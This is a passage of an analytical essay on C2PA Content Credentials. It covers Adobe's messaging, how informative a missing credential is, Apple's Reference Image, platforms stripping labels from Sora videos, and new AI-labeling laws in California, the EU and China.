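From October 2024 Adobe again emphasized credit for creators. Adobe's (2024) press release for the Content Authenticity app had "Creator Protection and Attribution" in its title. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) reported that 91% of the creative professionals it had asked wanted a reliable way to attach attribution to their work. These people are also Adobe's customers. Parsons still spoke of a nutrition label, but according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Pushes Content Authenticity Forward With a Free Web App* (2024) he also likened a credential to a painter's signature. Adobe's help page for the app similarly says that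 applying credentials "is like signing your work".

Painters sign their work because they want the credit, whereas a food label exists for the buyer and often lists things the manufacturer would rather leave out. A self-declared credential works reasonably well as a signature but badly as a nutrition label. Much of the confusion DPReview found comes from Adobe offering both in the same form.

C2PA, the technical body, has been more cautious than the campaign, which told the Senate that "detection is not the answer". In its September 2025 explainer, C2PA says credentials are no "cure-all" and complement fact-checking, media literacy and forensic methods, including deepfake detection. In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, his review of 2025 for the Content Authenticity Initiative, Parsons lists proof of origin, copyright protection, brand safety and journalistic integrity among the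 uses of credentials. He hopes for a future where truth is "defended not by claims, but by verifiable context". That wording is odd, because a credential consists of claims, and "claim" is C2PA's own term for the part that the signer signs.

### How much of this language is Parsons' own?

Probably not much of the basic vocabulary is Parsons' own. In his interview with Cooper, Collomosse also talks about a digital nutrition label, an arms race and good actors, and he too says that just labeling content as "AI" tells people little. Adobe Research's *Restoring Trust and Empowering Artists with Content Credentials* quotes another Adobe researcher who rejects the role of "arbiter of truth". Rao described detection as an arms race in the same month of 2020 as Parsons did. The food comparison was also popular outside Adobe. Digiday reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called nutrition labels for AI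 models "a great idea" at a Senate hearing in May 2023.

The project also predates Parsons' involvement. Collomosse had already led ARCHANGEL, a trial in which several national archives recorded the provenance of digital records in a shared database. Collomosse says he and several colleagues at Adobe created the CAI in 2019 because they saw provenance as a key part of the answer. Parsons joined the following year.

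Parsons' influence is easier to see in how the argument reached people outside the field. When reporters asked him to explain it, he used the examples of sugary food and the five-mile label. He also presented the candidate's photograph to the Senate and asked Congress to consider requiring credentials on campaign material. The software his team supplied may have mattered more than these examples. Rolling Stone used the CAI's open-source code to display the history of Haviv's photographs on its website, and Parsons told the CSIS audience he was happy that Adobe had little to do with building the display.

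## Has provenance done better in practice?

Parsons predicts that once credentials are common, people will distrust media without them. If so, provenance would help expose fakes as well as defend real pictures, because a forger's unsigned file would stand out. But a missing credential is weaker evidence of a fake when many authentic files lack one too.

### When is a missing credential suspicious?

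Suppose a share *q* of authentic media shows viewers a credential, and deceptive media never does. A deceptive file then always lacks a credential, while an authentic file lacks one with probability 1 − *q*. A missing credential therefore multiplies the odds that a file is deceptive by

1 / (1 − *q*).

The table applies this to a million files, of which 1% are deceptive.

| Authentic media showing a credential (*q*) | Authentic files without one | Deceptive files without one | Chance that a file without one is deceptive |
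|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 940,500 | 10,000 | 1.05% |
| 50% | 495,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

If only 5% of authentic files carry credentials, a missing credential is almost useless as a warning. Even at 95%, about five out of six files without a credential are authentic, so a missing credential is hardly a better warning than a flag from the illustrative detector, which was right 16% of the time. People who distrusted every unsigned picture would make the same kind of error that Parsons criticizes in detectors, about as often.

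The calculation also overstates the benefit of provenance, because some deceptive media shows a credential, such as a signed photograph with a false caption. If a share *r* of deceptive files shows one, the multiplier falls to (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*). With *q* at 95% and *r* at 50%, a file without a credential has only a 9% chance of being deceptive.

Platforms matter as much as cameras, since *q* includes only the credentials that viewers can see. If photographers signed 95% of authentic pictures but platforms showed the credentials on only half of those, *q* would be 47.5%, and the chance in the last column would be 1.9%.

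The prediction works much better for a single publisher who signs everything and posts it where the credentials survive. For media in general, Young and colleagues treat the outcome Parsons predicts as a danger. They want more research on how to display credentials, and more media literacy, so that people don't discredit legitimate media without a provenance record.

### Who signs pictures now?

Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a C2PA credential to photos from their built-in camera app, and Sony has offered signing on some professional cameras, mainly to news organizations. Apple followed in September 2026 with Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro feature that appears to be separate from C2PA. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls it Apple's "own approach" and compares it with C2PA's. Gregory has worked on trusted cameras at WITNESS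 and on C2PA's guiding principles, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

In Apple's Reference mode, the camera sensor signs its raw data before the rest of the phone can process it. The phone's security chip then signs the accompanying metadata, such as zoom and exposure, and timestamps set the earliest and latest times the owner could have taken the picture. The owner can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. The owner gets a normal photo to edit freely and a reference version that shows what the sensor captured.

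This should be very useful to somebody whose real photograph is called a fake. It also addresses a weakness in conventional offline cameras, which Young and colleagues say can't provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware. But a signature from the sensor doesn't rule out a photograph of a screen, and Gregory notes that the white paper doesn't specify whether Apple's fraud checks look for one. The owner also has to switch the mode on before taking the picture. Most people don't expect to have to defend a photograph later, so I suspect few iPhone pictures will have a reference version.

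The British government is testing the single-publisher case. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, it began a trial in October 2026 of credentials on "some of our digital content", to run over the following weeks. As long as it signs only some of its content, the public can't infer anything from an unsigned video. Readers also have to check each file with a separate tool, such as Adobe's. The announcement says they can verify that nobody has changed the content "in a misleading way". That claim is too strong, because a credential can't show whether an edit is misleading.

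### What happens when a signed video leaves home?

The best-known failure involved videos from OpenAI's AI video generator, Sora. Weatherbed reported in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* (The Verge, October 2025) that OpenAI, which sat on C2PA's steering committee, embedded C2PA credentials in every clip Sora generated. Yet Weatherbed had seen no AI label on the Sora videos that people reposted to X, Instagram and TikTok. One apparent Sora video, of a man catching a baby falling from a window, had almost two million views on TikTok. Somebody seemed to have blurred out the Sora watermark, and thousands of commenters were arguing over whether the video was real.

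Parsons replied that he saw "meaningful progress across the industry" and that people need clear information about how content is made. This didn't answer the complaint that viewers weren't getting information that already existed. He had been more direct the year before, when he wrote "To be clear, we agree" in response to critics who said that secure metadata alone, or watermarks alone, might not be enough to stop misinformation.

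Weatherbed's evidence came mostly from her own browsing, but a controlled test the same month gave similar results. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) found that only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

A smaller test from late 2026 suggests that the problem persists. LinkedIn says it shows an icon on any image that has Content Credentials. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, describes posting a Photoshop export there. The icon appeared while he was writing the post but disappeared once he published it, although an image from Firefly, Adobe's AI generator, kept its icon. This shows that a platform can support the standard and receive an image's credential but still not show it to readers, though two uploads are too few to measure how often this happens on LinkedIn.

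A platform can drop or hide the record without breaking the cryptography, and neither C2PA nor the person who signed the file can do much about it. Detectors have an advantage here because they need only the file. Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, told Weatherbed that C2PA is "a fine solution" but not on its own. He sells the alternative, but his company is also a C2PA member, and the Sora case supports his view.

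### What do readers make of a credential?

Parsons co-authored a study of this question, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023). In an online experiment, 595 people in the United States and Britain rated how much they trusted pictures and videos on social media and how accurate they thought they were, with and without provenance information. As Parsons hopes it will, the information often lowered trust and led people to doubt deceptive media, especially when it revealed that somebody had combined several images into one.

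The same experiment tested incomplete and invalid records, which sometimes led people to disbelieve honest media. Participants tended to confuse the credibility of the record with that of the picture. This is a serious problem because platforms and editing programs damage honest people's records all the time. The study predates most of today's cameras and labels, so I would trust the direction of its results more than their size. It also showed participants the information, which most viewers today would have to look for.

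In 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on images whose files contained industry-standard signs of AI use, including some photographs that people had only retouched. Photographers complained, and Brinsa recounts that Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into a menu for images it detected as AI-edited, but kept it visible on those it detected as wholly AI-generated. The move made the label less misleading on edited photographs, but also much easier to miss.

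And as Parsons concedes, provenance is no "silver bullet" against people who knowingly share a fake. Nor is detection.

### Reversed signals and private people

Attackers can also use the signals to mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. The first kind would add to the liar's dividend, because a tool meant to verify a real recording would appear to discredit it.

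Their main remedy is to back up the signed record with a watermark. They also want verification sites to show which part of a picture was edited, with thumbnails of the earlier versions where possible. A viewer could then see that an AI tool had changed one corner of a photograph rather than generated the whole scene.

Young and colleagues also suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate the weaker ones. This seems right to me, but many authentic photographs come from devices that can't meet the higher standard. If viewers see no credential on those pictures, *q* falls and a missing credential becomes even less informative.

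Privacy is another reason why honest media may have no credential. A witness filming police violence may not want a file that reveals a name, a location or a particular phone. Parsons answered in 2023 that people could choose what to disclose. But if the public came to distrust unsigned media, as he predicts, the people whose footage most needs to be believed would lose credibility by leaving it unsigned.

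Better design can reduce this conflict. Gregory praises Apple for not tying trust in an image to the photographer's identity. Every finished Reference Image has the same Apple signature, and the system doesn't need location data. But the owner has to send the negative to Apple's servers and rely on Apple to certify it. For most people that is probably better than signing with their own name, though it gives one company a lot of power over which pictures count as verified.

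### From "opt-in" to compulsory

Parsons described credentials as "opt-in" in 2023, but Adobe's own apps now attach them automatically when someone uses generative AI. This metadata may include the app and AI model, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI generated the whole file or only modified it. The fuller editing history remains optional.

Adobe cites the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act as reasons. The California act covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one. They must also supply a free "AI detection tool", which only has to recognize the provider's own output and report any provenance data. The EU duty applies to providers of generative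 AI, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that a grace period for older systems has just ended. China acted first, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*.

| Date | Place | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China | AI services label the metadata of their output, and platforms check for the label and show a notice |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Large AI providers add hidden disclosures |
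| August 2, 2026 | European Union | Providers of new AI systems mark output in machine-readable form |
| December 2, 2026 | European Union | The same duty reaches systems that were on the market before August 2 |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms detect provenance data, show it and don't knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and phones offer a hidden disclosure, switched on by default |

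The duties already in force cover AI output, so they do almost nothing to increase the share of authentic photographs with a credential. The 2027 rule on platforms could matter more. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a copy of the amending law in a database of AI legislation, sets the threshold at two million monthly users and the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. If California enforces the rule, platforms will have a reason to fix the problem that Weatherbed described. But the ban on stripping credentials applies only where compliance is "technically feasible" and the platform acts knowingly. In August, the legislature was considering two bills, SB 1000 and AB 2713, that would change some of the act's requirements.

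The law distinguishes personal provenance data from data about the device or system, and its ban on stripping protects only device or system data and digital signatures. It doesn't count information inside a signature as personal, so a photographer who signs under her own name shouldn't rely on a platform to remove her name.

### The Times and Photoshop 2027

Compulsory marking contributed to The New York Times' ban on using Photoshop 2027 and all later updates for freelance assignments. According to Brinsa, the photography editors didn't name a specific feature, and nobody has pointed to a Times photograph that Photoshop altered or mislabeled. The ban was a precaution against photographers using generative AI without noticing.

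The worry is reasonable. Adobe says that only generative tools trigger the automatic metadata, not traditional AI features, but photographers can't always tell which kind they are using. Photoshop's Remove tool, for example, has an "Auto" mode that automatically selects whether to use generative AI. Brinsa doesn't claim that this tool prompted the ban. When he tried Photoshop 2027, he used a generative tool and found the AI record in every JPEG he exported, even with both credential settings at "None". A warning appeared only at export, after he had made the edit.

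The system arguably worked, since he used generative AI and the file disclosed it. The Times bars generative AI from its news photographs, so its editors should want to know when a freelancer has used it, even by mistake. But Adobe leaves visible labels to the platforms, which can reduce a detailed record to an "AI" tag. A photographer who removed a speck of dust could then get the same tag as somebody who fabricated a riot scene. EU law exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Adobe and the platforms still have to decide what counts as standard editing.

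The Times still supports provenance metadata, according to a PetaPixel report that Brinsa cites. In 2021 its researchers built a prototype that traced a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. But the older software may not protect the paper's photographers. In November a professional photographer using Photoshop 2026 complained that Instagram was labeling his clients' pictures as AI-generated, although he had started from ordinary camera files.
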